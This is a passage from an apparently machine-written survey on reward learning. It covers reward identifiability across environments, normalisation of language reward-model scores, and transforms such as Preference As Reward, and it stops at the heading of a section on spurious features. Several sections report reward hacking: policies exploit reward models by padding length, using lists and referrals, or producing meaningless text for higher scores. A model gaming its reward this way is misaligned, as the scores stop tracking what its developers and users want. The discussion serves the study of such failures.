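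Outside a benchmark, the user's preferences may also be truly irregular. The engineer then has to look at the transitions that stand out and ask someone whether those rewards are right.

### Limits of inspecting an equivalent reward

A simplified reward may be easier or harder to optimise than the equivalent original, so a policy trained on the original can behave differently from what the simplified version suggests, as the one-step learner that stopped at B in the chain did. Jenner and Gleave consider this a problem mainly in environments where training is difficult. Training on the simplified reward would remove the mismatch, but if that reward is sparse, learning is often slow.

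They also say their equivalence class is too small in one respect. Few users need a reward to work under all possible dynamics, and a wider class could remove more noise. But the simplified reward would then be equivalent to the original in fewer environments. If the engineer allows any change that keeps the best policy for the corridor with door A open, the search can erase the difference between rooms B and C.

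### Making language reward models readable

The framework helps little with language models, because shaping can only shift all the scores for a prompt by the same amount. Minimising the absolute-value cost subtracts the median score for each prompt, which doesn't explain why one response scored higher than another. The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* still gives Jenner and Gleave's method as its example of evaluating a reward through an equivalent readable form, but recent work on language reward models mostly takes other approaches.

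One approach is to build a reward model that is readable from the start. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, represent the model's internal activity as a few active features from a very large set, and make the score a weighted sum of them. The sum gives the score exactly, but the feature labels are less certain because another language model, GPT-4o, writes them based on passages that activate each feature. The weights can also mislead. A feature that GPT-4o associated with calculations and programming has a positive weight, but if it mostly reflects the topic of the prompt, it raises the scores of all the responses together and has no effect on which one wins.

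More generally, an exact breakdown of a score may not show what would change it (Nadaf, 2026, *reward-lens*). The score of an ordinary reward model is also a sum of contributions from its internal components. Nadaf calculated these contributions for two widely used models, then swapped each component's activity between a better and a worse response to measure the effect on the score. The average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, so components with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects. This may be because other components compensate.

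Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, approximate a reward model by a weighted sum of a few objectives written in plain language. Their program repeatedly looks for responses that the current list explains badly, asks a language model to propose a missing objective, and keeps the proposal that most improves the fit. When scored by the original reward model, policies trained on the approximation earned over 90 per cent of the reward earned by policies trained on the original.

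For a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, one run gave a weight of 0.35 to specific practical advice, 0.27 to length and 0.08 to permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. The program found an undesirable objective of this kind in 58.8 per cent of 34 runs, while asking a language model to list objectives never found one. Unlike an equivalent reward, however, an approximation can leave out whatever contributes least to the fit, which may be the fault the engineer is looking for. The method also needs versions of a policy saved throughout its training, so it cannot replace a check before training.

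He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, avoid that requirement by explaining individual comparisons. They train a language model to name behaviours that made a reward model prefer one response to another. To test an explanation, they add the behaviour to the losing response, remove it from the winner, and check that the scores move as predicted. Between 38 and 48 per cent of the explanations passed both checks, compared with 35 to 38 per cent of GPT-4o's. Imperfect rewriting may account for some of the failures, but an engineer should still run the checks before believing any particular explanation.

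### Evidence from readers

Jenner and Gleave judged readability from their own plots and did not test it on other people. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) explained rewards by showing pairs of alternative courses of action. However, they tested the explanations on a neural network in place of a human reader.

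Experiments with people give some indirect support for simplification. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports that people understood rewards less well, and found the task harder, when the rewards had more features. Showing people the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity. Summaries also helped, and reduced the effort for complex rewards. The support is indirect because the sparsity cost reduces the number of transitions with a noticeable reward, not the number of features.

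In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different rewards and asked 100 people to identify which reward an agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. People who saw a video of the agent in a similar situation were right 53.0 per cent of the time, and those who saw a saliency map were right 22.5 per cent of the time. How well people thought they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy, so an engineer's impression that a plot is clearer is weak evidence that it is clearer.

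The participants never saw a reward function, so the success of the videos does not show that watching behaviour works better than reading rewards. In a separate experiment by Chen and colleagues, people chose the correct objective from four options 39.9 per cent of the time after seeing selected examples of a model's changing responses, and 25.5 per cent of the time after seeing random ones.

None of these studies tested whether people find more faults in a simplified reward than in the equivalent original. Researchers could test this by planting a known error in a reward, showing the original and simplified versions to different groups, and counting how many people in each group find the error.

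## Choosing a reward that survives changed dynamics

Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal chance, and a safe alternative gives a reward of 0.5. An *even* reward assigns 1 to either outcome, and an *uneven* reward assigns 4 to X and −2 to Y. Both average 1, so they favour the action by the same margin, and an observer can't tell them apart by watching somebody choose in this environment. They differ only by S'-redistribution, which moves reward between possible next states. If Y becomes 90 per cent likely, the even reward still averages 1, but the uneven one averages 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.4, which makes the safe alternative better under that reward.

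A reward distance can show that these two rewards differ, but not which one the demonstrator has. To choose between them, an engineer needs either more data or an assumption about what the reward is like.

Shaping can cause the same problem if the learned reward depends only on the state and action, because the shaping then uses the next state's average potential under the old dynamics.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

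Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid this by learning the shaping separately and then discarding it. In their method, a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from those of a policy in training, while the policy learns to make the two indistinguishable. The discriminator's estimate of the probability that a transition came from the demonstrator is

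D = e^f / (e^f + π(a | s))

If f can be any function of state and action, it ends up as the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities, which is the reward that merely copies habits. Fu and colleagues therefore give it two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms have the same form as reward shaping, so they can absorb the part of f that depends on the dynamics. After training, the engineer keeps only g. In a deterministic environment where the true reward depends only on the state, the ideal solution for g is the true reward plus a constant.

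The theorem behind this assumes that the environment is *decomposable*, meaning that chains of links connect all its states. Two states are linked if the system can reach either of them in one step from the same state. Two state-only rewards that explain the same behaviour can then differ only by a constant, so they give the same policies under all dynamics.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that links are not enough if the demonstrator has too few actions. For example, X and Y are linked, but the demonstrator cannot choose between them. A state-only reward of 4 in X and −2 in Y therefore fits the demonstrations as well as a reward of 1 in both. The theorem does hold for deterministic environments, and for random ones where each state has at least as many actions with independent effects as possible next states.

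Fu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run forwards. They shrank and disabled two of its legs, then trained new policies. Training on the state-only reward gave a score of 130.3, compared with 315.5 for the true reward and −58.8 for a policy that imitated the original behaviour. Restricting the learned reward to the state can lower performance if the true reward depends on more than the state. On another running task, with no change in dynamics, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the unrestricted version 1,839.8. The method can also fail for other reasons, as it did in PointMaze even with the original walls.

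An engineer can check whether a state-only reward is plausible before relying on one. Cao and colleagues proved that such a reward can explain a maximum-entropy demonstrator's policy only if some set of state values v satisfies, for every state and every pair of actions a and b,

α[log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)] = γ Σ_s′ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)] v(s′)

where α is the weight on the bonus for unpredictability. There are usually many more equations than unknowns, so a solution is unlikely to exist by accident. If there is none, a least-squares fit gives a reward that depends on the action as little as possible, in one sense.

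### Demonstrations in several environments

Observing the same preferences under different dynamics can replace the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. Suppose the demonstrator follows the exponential formula with β = 1. If X and Y are equally likely, the demonstrator would take the action 62 per cent of the time under either the even or the uneven reward. If Y has a probability of 90 per cent, the rate is still 62 per cent under the even reward but 13 per cent under the uneven one, so a dozen or so choices would probably be enough to tell the two rewards apart.

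For a maximum-entropy demonstrator in one environment, Cao and colleagues showed that an engineer can pick any number v(s) for each state and find exactly one reward that fits:

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

A second environment gives another expression for the same reward, with its own policy, transition probabilities and values. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for each state and action, with two unknowns for each state. If the environments differ enough, only a constant remains undetermined. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails if shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second can produce the same result, apart from adding constants.

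*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a computer can run. With |S| states, the matrix of the equations must have rank 2|S| − 1. All 100 of the paper's randomly generated pairs of environments passed. Changing only the discount factor can also be enough, as it was in the paper's hundred-state gridworld, but an engineer would then have to know how much each demonstrator discounts the future.

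A deadline can have a similar effect within one environment. Choices at the last step depend only on immediate rewards and any known final payment, and choices at each earlier step also depend on one more step of future reward. Cao and colleagues extended a 2021 theorem by Kim and colleagues that uses this fact. If the reward does not change over time, moves are deterministic, and the system can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d moves, then behaviour over d + 1 steps determines the reward up to a constant.

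These theorems assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. Skalse and Abate point out that the theorems therefore don't cover the ambiguity that arises when the reward also depends on the next state.

Rolland and colleagues also proved that no number of demonstrators can fully identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the system's actions. A reward bonus for windy days doesn't affect any choice, so we can't infer it from behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless unless a new environment gives the system some control over the wind.

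### How different the environments must be

Two environments can pass the rank test and still make the reward hard to identify in practice. If the engineer watches the demonstrator with Y at 50 per cent and then at 51 per cent, the environments differ enough that unlimited data would identify the reward. But in the second environment, the demonstrator would take the action 62.2 per cent of the time under the even reward and 60.8 per cent under the uneven one, so distinguishing them would take thousands of choices.

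*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example where the learned reward is the exact negative of the true one. Actions have no effect on the next state in one training environment and almost none in the other, so both demonstrators look nearly optimal under either reward. The rank test still passes, but in a new environment where actions control the next state, the learned reward leads to a loss of about 4.81.

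They propose measuring the difference between environments with *principal angles*, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. For each environment, the space consists of everything that shaping can add to a reward there. The smallest angle is always zero, because both spaces contain the constants, so the next smallest, θ₂, is the one that matters. If both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then optimising it in any environment loses at most

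ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times worse. With only one training environment, the guarantee covers only similar dynamics and weakens as the largest angle between the old environment and the new one grows.

The constants make these bounds very loose. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound grows exponentially with 1 / (1 − γ). The angles are therefore more useful for choosing environments than for predicting a loss. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's gridworld, where wind blew north for one demonstrator and east for the other, stronger wind increased the angle and improved transfer to new conditions.

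### Preferring rewards with a simple structure

When no more demonstrations are available, an engineer can choose the reward with the simplest structure among those that fit the existing ones. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) applies this idea to rewards that change over time, such as those of somebody who explores, then looks for water, then goes home.

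They assume that the reward changes rarely. Their algorithm starts at the last time step and works backwards, extending an interval for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour, then starts a new interval. They proved that this finds the smallest possible number of changes, but the algorithm needs a lot of data. On a five-by-five grid with five true changes, it found all five from eight million runs but only about one from 200,000.

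They also assume that the rewards at all time steps are combinations of the same few unknown features. A matrix with the reward at each time step as a column therefore has low rank. Minimising rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values.

The low-rank method was tested by learning a reward on an open grid and optimising it on grids with barriers or sticky squares. The score was the log-likelihood the new policy assigned to correct behaviour, so higher is better.

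| Policy | Barriers | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Trained on the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Original policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Trained on a learned reward that cannot vary over time | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The reward with the wrong structure did worse than reusing the old policy. The low-rank assumption was correct here because the true reward had two features, so the test shows how well the method works when its assumption holds. In the example with X and Y, a preference for simplicity would select the even reward whether or not that was the demonstrator's reward.

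### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Changing the environment is sometimes much easier than collecting a demonstration. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an early result for a learner that can choose any environment. The number of environments it needs to identify a reward on d states to within ε grows only as log(d/ε).

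Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the more realistic case of a fixed list of environments and a limited number of demonstrations. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with a known amount of randomness.

For each environment P, the method calculates a matrix H_P, the second derivative of the best achievable return with respect to the feature weights. For a change v in the weights, vᵀH_P v measures how strongly the expert's behaviour responds to v. If this value is zero, demonstrations in P provide no information about v. The directions orthogonal to all such changes form the *identifiable subspace* of P.

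Suppose the weights are the payments x, y and z for X, Y and the safe alternative. When X and Y are equally likely, behaviour reveals only 0.5x + 0.5y − z. When Y is 90 per cent likely, it reveals only 0.1x + 0.9y − z. Each subspace has one dimension, and together they span two of the three dimensions. The missing dimension corresponds to adding the same amount to all three payments, which never affects the choice.

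To decide where to send the expert next, Villin and colleagues add up the matrices from all k rounds so far to get H_k. The *information gain* of an environment is the largest value of

vᵀH_P v / vᵀH_k v

over the directions v about which H_k contains some information. It is large if P would reveal a lot about something that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. The loss in P is at most roughly this gain multiplied by a measure of the remaining error in the weights. The environment with the highest gain is therefore both the one where the current reward could fail worst and the most useful one for the next demonstration. The procedure is:

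1. Ask for demonstrations in each environment in turn, as a warm-up.
2. Find the weights that bring the demonstrations as close as possible to optimal across all the environments used so far.
3. Use these weights to estimate the information gain of every environment.
4. Ask for demonstrations in the one with the highest gain, then return to step 2.

The warm-up is needed because the matrices depend on the true weights, and estimates from very little data could send the expert to the wrong places. In theory, it should continue until there is enough information about even the least-known identifiable direction. Nobody can calculate that point without knowing the reward, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up in their experiments.

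After n rounds with m demonstrations each, their guarantee limits the loss in any environment P to the order of

d⋆ d_U / (nm) + g⊥(P) B²

ignoring logarithms. Here d_U is the number of dimensions that the listed environments identify together, d⋆ is a similar number adjusted for noise, and B limits the size of the weights. The guarantee requires that the warm-up take no more than half the rounds and that m not be too large. The number of environments on the list affects only the length of the warm-up.

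The term g⊥(P) measures how much behaviour in P depends on directions that no listed environment reveals. It is zero for listed environments but can be positive for others. When it is positive, more demonstrations from the listed environments won't reduce it, because the list lacks an environment that reveals those directions.

The experiments used simulated experts in random environments with 20 states and five actions. The ten environments in a "uniformly diverse" list differed from each other by similar amounts, while the ten in an "arbitrarily diverse" list included some that were similar and others that were very different. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. "Environment design" is a 2024 method by Buening and colleagues that searches for environments where the current reward is likely to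 do badly.

| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helped most on the mixed list, where its loss with warm-up was 30 per cent lower than the loss from taking turns. On the uniform list, its loss was only 7 per cent lower. A reward learned in one environment transferred worse than copied behaviour, so learning a reward is not always more robust than copying behaviour.

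In a second experiment, with 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking turns did with 100, but the guarantee does not apply to that version. The version with a warm-up caught up with the one without after about 60 demonstrations.

The method often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. A maximum-entropy expert then wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally good. A person might give up or keep pushing at a wall, and the method would wrongly infer a preference from this. Villin and colleagues show that departures from the assumed model add an error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal, but they did not test the method on people.

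Other work from 2026 chooses environments for different kinds of feedback. *CRED* (2026) designs an environment and a pair of behaviours for a person to compare. It reports learning more accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than existing methods, both in simulations, including navigation and moving objects over a table, and in a user study. Larian and colleagues first select environments that rule out different rewards, then look within each one for informative feedback that uses little of the budget. This led to substantially lower regret in new environments than spreading feedback uniformly with the same budget.

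### When processing is enough

Processing alone is enough if every reward that fits the data leads to a good policy in the new environment. Rolland and colleagues proved that, with demonstrations from two environments, this holds for a third exactly when demonstrations there would not narrow down the reward any further. An engineer can check this by comparing the ranks of two matrices, which requires the third environment's transition probabilities but no new demonstrations.

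Suppose the engineer has demonstrations with Y at 50 and at 90 per cent, and the system will run with Y at 70 per cent. The action's value at 70 per cent is the average of its values at 50 and 90 per cent, so any reward that fits both sets of demonstrations will give the right choice. Similarly, in Rolland and colleagues' windy gridworld, demonstrations under four wind patterns were enough to choose the right actions under any other pattern, even though the full reward remained ambiguous.

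If the check fails, processing can reduce the possible loss. If Y was 50 per cent likely in all the demonstrations but is 90 per cent likely in the new environment, taking the action loses 1.9 if the uneven reward is correct, while the safe alternative loses 0.5 if the even reward is correct. An engineer who cannot collect more data could therefore choose a reward that favours the safe alternative. Lazzati and Metelli develop methods for choosing a reward that is robust to this kind of ambiguity.

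The engineer needs new data to tell which reward is right, but could get it without demonstrations in the new environment by asking the user to compare X with Y directly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a user with the even reward would pick X half the time, and one with the uneven reward would pick it 99.8 per cent of the time, so about ten comparisons would be enough.

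## Centring, scaling and bounding reward-model scores

For language models, the size of the reward scores matters because engineers weigh them against the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Changed dynamics are not a concern, since each episode lasts only one step.

### The objective with a penalty

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write the usual training objective as

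J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β E[KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

Here x is a prompt, y is a response from the policy π, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π gives more probability to responses that π_ref rarely produces.

Rearranging the terms for one prompt turns the objective into

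β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), where π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is at its highest, zero, when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, and its odds between two responses are the reference policy's odds multiplied by e^((r₁ − r₂)/β).

In a single-step setting, potential shaping only adds a number b(x) to every score for a prompt x. As with Bradley-Terry comparisons, this does not change the result. The factor e^(b(x)/β) appears in both the numerator of π* and Z(x), so it cancels.

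These shifts also allow a simple canonical form. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) subtracts β log Z(x) from each score, which leaves β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), and proves that this picks exactly one reward from each class. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, their scores are 2 and 0, and β is 1. The canonical scores are 0.57 and −1.43, and original scores of 102 and 100 would give the same result.

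Multiplying the scores changes the best policy. At β = 1, a gap of 2 between two responses' scores multiplies the odds of the better one by e² = 7.4. Doubling every score widens the gap to 4 and raises the factor to 54.6. If the reference policy gives the two responses equally often, the better one's share rises to 88 per cent with the original scores and 98 per cent with the doubled ones. Two reward models with identical rankings can therefore produce different policies, so Lamparth and colleagues want anyone correcting a reward to report its scale before and after.

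Best-of-N selection doesn't have this sensitivity, because it uses only the order of the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that to pick the best response, the reward needs to be correct only up to a monotone transformation, meaning any change that keeps the scores in order.

The spacing of the scores also affects how fast the policy improves during training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount. The limit grows as the variance of the scores among the policy's own responses shrinks, and it doubles when that variance falls to an eighth of its original value.

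They tested this on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model in place of the true reward and putting all the rewards on a common scale. One reward ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave the responses similar scores. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on rewards that ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. With enough training, however, the true reward levels off sooner under the inaccurate rewards and may fall.

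### Subtracting a reference score

*Centring* subtracts the score of a reference response, or the average score of several, from the score of a response to the same prompt. Suppose a cooking answer scores 5 and its reference scores 4, while a tax answer scores 2 and its reference scores 0. The centred scores are 1 and 2, so the tax answer is the bigger improvement on its reference.

Because the subtraction depends only on the prompt, it doesn't change the best policy, but it can make training steadier by reducing the variance of the gradient estimates. An engineer can also deal with the arbitrary offset earlier, while fitting the reward model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) adds a penalty for each comparison of 0.001 times the squared sum of the two scores, which pulls the average score towards zero.

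### Dividing by the spread

*Whitening* subtracts the average score of a batch of responses and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Lamparth and colleagues explain that the division acts like multiplying the penalty coefficient β by the standard deviation. If β is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 4, the policy trains as if β were 0.2. This effective β changes during training as the standard deviation changes.

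Many developers now normalise within each prompt instead. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and its variants as a standard component of language-model training. GRPO draws a group of responses to one prompt and gives each an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

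where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

Doubling all the scores has almost no effect on these advantages, so GRPO largely removes the sensitivity to overall scale. It also removes information about how much better one response is than another. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example in which seven of eight responses tie and one scores slightly higher. The top response gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, however small the gap is. If the gap is smaller than the reward model's typical error, training reinforces noise as strongly as it would a real difference.

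Dividing rewards by their standard deviation also changes the strength of the penalty from prompt to prompt. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the effective coefficient is β times the standard deviation for that prompt, so the penalty is relatively weak where the policy almost always gives the same answer.

Using a different divisor for each prompt can reverse the ranking of policies. Suppose a change in the policy raises the average score by 3 on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on another, which is a net gain. If the scores on those prompts have standard deviations of 6 and 1, dividing by them gives changes of +0.5 and −1, which is a net loss.

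Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the group's standard deviation. Bay (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explains that GRPO does, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups whose standard deviation is zero. *Sample What You Say* (2026) also omits the division, because in that method the size of the advantage measures how far the model is from its target.

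The experimental results are mixed. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, 2026) found that dividing by each prompt's standard deviation worked best for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the options were statistically indistinguishable for one with 7 billion. On AppWorld, a benchmark for AI agents, *SeeUPO* (2026) reports an average success rate of 63.6 per cent when dividing by the batch's standard deviation and 62.4 per cent when dividing by the group's. For rewards that depend on the other responses in the group, such as a bonus for diversity, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found that dividing by the standard deviation moved training's convergence point by up to 0.19.

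An engineer who has chosen a scale deliberately can avoid these side effects by using fixed statistics. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) measures each reward's mean and standard deviation once, keeps them for the rest of training, and clips extreme values. This puts different kinds of reward, such as 0-or-1 checks and a reward model's scores, on a common scale before they are added together.

### The log-sigmoid transform

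Centring scores and dividing them by a fixed number keeps the gaps between them in the same proportions. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, argued that these proportions are a problem. A Bradley-Terry score measures how consistently people would prefer a response, not how much better the response is. For example, almost everybody might prefer an answer with one typo removed, but few would consider it a great improvement.

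They call a response "good" if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they want the trained policy to produce each response in proportion to

π_ref(y | x) × P(good | x, y)^(1/β)

The best policy under the penalty has this form if the reward is log P(good | x, y). By the Bradley-Terry formula, P(good | x, y) is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. The new reward is therefore

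u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

Suppose one response beats the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent of the time. At β = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the reference policy's odds of the second response over the first by ten, while training on the transformed scores multiplies them by only 1.01. For scores well below the reference, the transform is almost a straight line, so training still strongly rewards improvements to bad responses.

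Centring is essential before applying the log-sigmoid because the function is curved, so its slope at a score of 3 differs from its slope at 103. Wang and colleagues found that centring alone made no difference and the log-sigmoid alone gave worse results than the raw scores. For helpfulness, they set the reference score at an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they based it on variations of "I can't answer that."

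The transform also gives a principled way to combine rewards. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent given the prompt and response, the sum of the two transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that the response is both helpful and harmless. Suppose one response has a 90 per cent chance of being good in each respect, while another has a 45 per cent chance in one and 99 per cent in the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, because the second response's very high score makes up for its poor one. The transformed sum favours the first response, because its joint probability is 81 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the second.

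In tests with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, policies trained on transformed rewards beat those trained on raw rewards at every distance from the starting model, according to two separate evaluators. The policies trained on transformed rewards also relied less on the shortcuts of formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional.

### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the sigmoid without the logarithm. ("Shaping" in their title means any adjustment of a reward, not just potential shaping.) Their method, Preference As Reward, samples M responses from the reference policy and averages the reward model's estimated probabilities that the new response would beat each of them:

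r′(x, y) = (1/M) Σ_m σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_m))

The result always lies between 0 and 1. With one reference response, the two transforms give:

| Score relative to the reference | Log-sigmoid | Preference As Reward |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | −8.000 | 0.0003 |
| −4 | −4.018 | 0.018 |
| 0 | −0.693 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.018 | 0.982 |
| 8 | −0.0003 | 0.9997 |

The log-sigmoid and Preference As Reward both nearly remove the incentive to raise a score from 4 to 8. However, the log-sigmoid still gives a terrible response a much lower reward than a bad one, while Preference As Reward gives the two nearly the same reward.

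The incentive that remains at high scores depends on the penalty coefficient β. At β = 1, going from 4 to 8 multiplies the odds by 54.6 with raw scores and by 1.02 with Preference As Reward. But Fu and colleagues set β to 0.005, at which the remaining reward gap of 0.018 would still multiply the odds by about 34 if training reached the optimum. Bounding the reward is therefore not enough to keep a policy close to the reference when the penalty is weak.

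Their main experiment used the two-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B and about 33,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward model chose the preferred response in about 70 per cent of test pairs. They trained policies for one pass through the data with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared each policy's responses with the starting model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The win rates below correct for response length.

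| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 2,008 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03 | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation from the mean | 0.0 | 3,096 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid, centred | 47.6 | 1,556 |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8 | 1,207 |

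Training on the raw reward failed completely, as scores kept rising while the responses became long and sometimes meaningless. Clipping also failed, even though it bounds the reward, perhaps because its limits move with the running mean.

After one pass through the data, min-max rescaling came within four points of Preference As Reward's win rate. At any given moment, this rescaling only shifts and shrinks the scores, so much of the improvement may have come from smaller scores rather than the shape of Preference As Reward's curve. Raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, which has the same effect on the optimum as dividing the scores by ten, also improved the win rate. A second pass gives better evidence for the curve, because the win rate then declined under min-max rescaling but held up under Preference As Reward.

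Fu and colleagues also found a reason to distrust high scores. The reward model's estimated probability that a response beats the reference tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points, but tracked them less closely above that.

The same team later tested the method on four base models with a different dataset and judge. Under PPO, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero when trained on the raw reward but stayed stable with Preference As Reward. Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate didn't collapse with either reward. The benefit was smaller under GRPO. Llama3.1-8B finished with a win rate of about 52 per cent on the raw reward, compared with 62 per cent on Preference As Reward, while Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better on the raw reward, at 84 per cent compared with 81 per cent.

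Fu and colleagues say the benefit is smaller because GRPO has no critic that large rewards could destabilise. Group normalisation may also undo some of the bounding. If seven responses score 0.982 and one scores 0.9997, GRPO gives the highest-scoring response an advantage of 2.47, the same as it would for a gap of 4 between raw scores.

They acknowledge that the method does little to improve the win rate of the best checkpoint (the best saved version of the policy). Its main benefit is that performance stays high for longer, so the timing of when to stop training can be less precise.

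### What each step changes

| Step | Order of responses to a prompt | Order of policies by average reward | Best policy under a fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a reference score | Kept | Kept | Unchanged |
| Dividing all scores by one fixed number | Kept | Kept | Changes as if β had changed |
| Dividing by each group's standard deviation | Kept | Can change | Changes by a different amount for each prompt |
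| Clipping | Kept, but with ties at the limits | Can change | Can change |
| Log-sigmoid of centred scores | Kept | Can change | Changes |
| Preference As Reward | Kept | Can change | Changes |

The two curved transforms are meant to change the order of policies, favouring reliable quality over occasional very high scores. Suppose three responses score 0, 2 and 6 relative to the reference. A policy that always gives the middle one averages 2, while a policy that alternates between the other two averages 3. After the sigmoid, the averages are 0.88 and 0.75, so the consistent policy ranks higher. Adding several transformed rewards together can also change the order of responses to a single prompt, as in the example of helpfulness and harmlessness.

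With a single reward, however, no step in the table can reverse a preference between two responses to the same prompt. Suppose a concise answer and a padded version of it score 1 and 3 above the reference, and they differ only because the reward model favours length. Preference As Reward turns these scores into 0.73 and 0.95. At β = 1, training then multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the concise one by 1.25 instead of 7.4, which still favours the padded answer. Best-of-N selection picks the padded answer with either set of scores.

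The transforms use only the total score, so they treat a high score the same way whether it came from accuracy or from length. An answer that deserved its extra two points would lose the same part of its advantage. Wang and colleagues observed a decline in lists and referrals, which one would expect from weaker pressure towards high scores in general. For the concise answer to score higher, an engineer has to identify length as the cause and correct the score for it.

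## Finding and removing spurious features in reward models

A *spurious feature* is a property that affects a reward model's score although it does not itself make a response better. Length is the best-known example. Others include Markdown formatting, a confident tone and agreement with the user. To make a reward model score a concise answer above a padded copy of it, an engineer has to know that length affects the score, how strongly, and in which direction.

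### How spurious features get in

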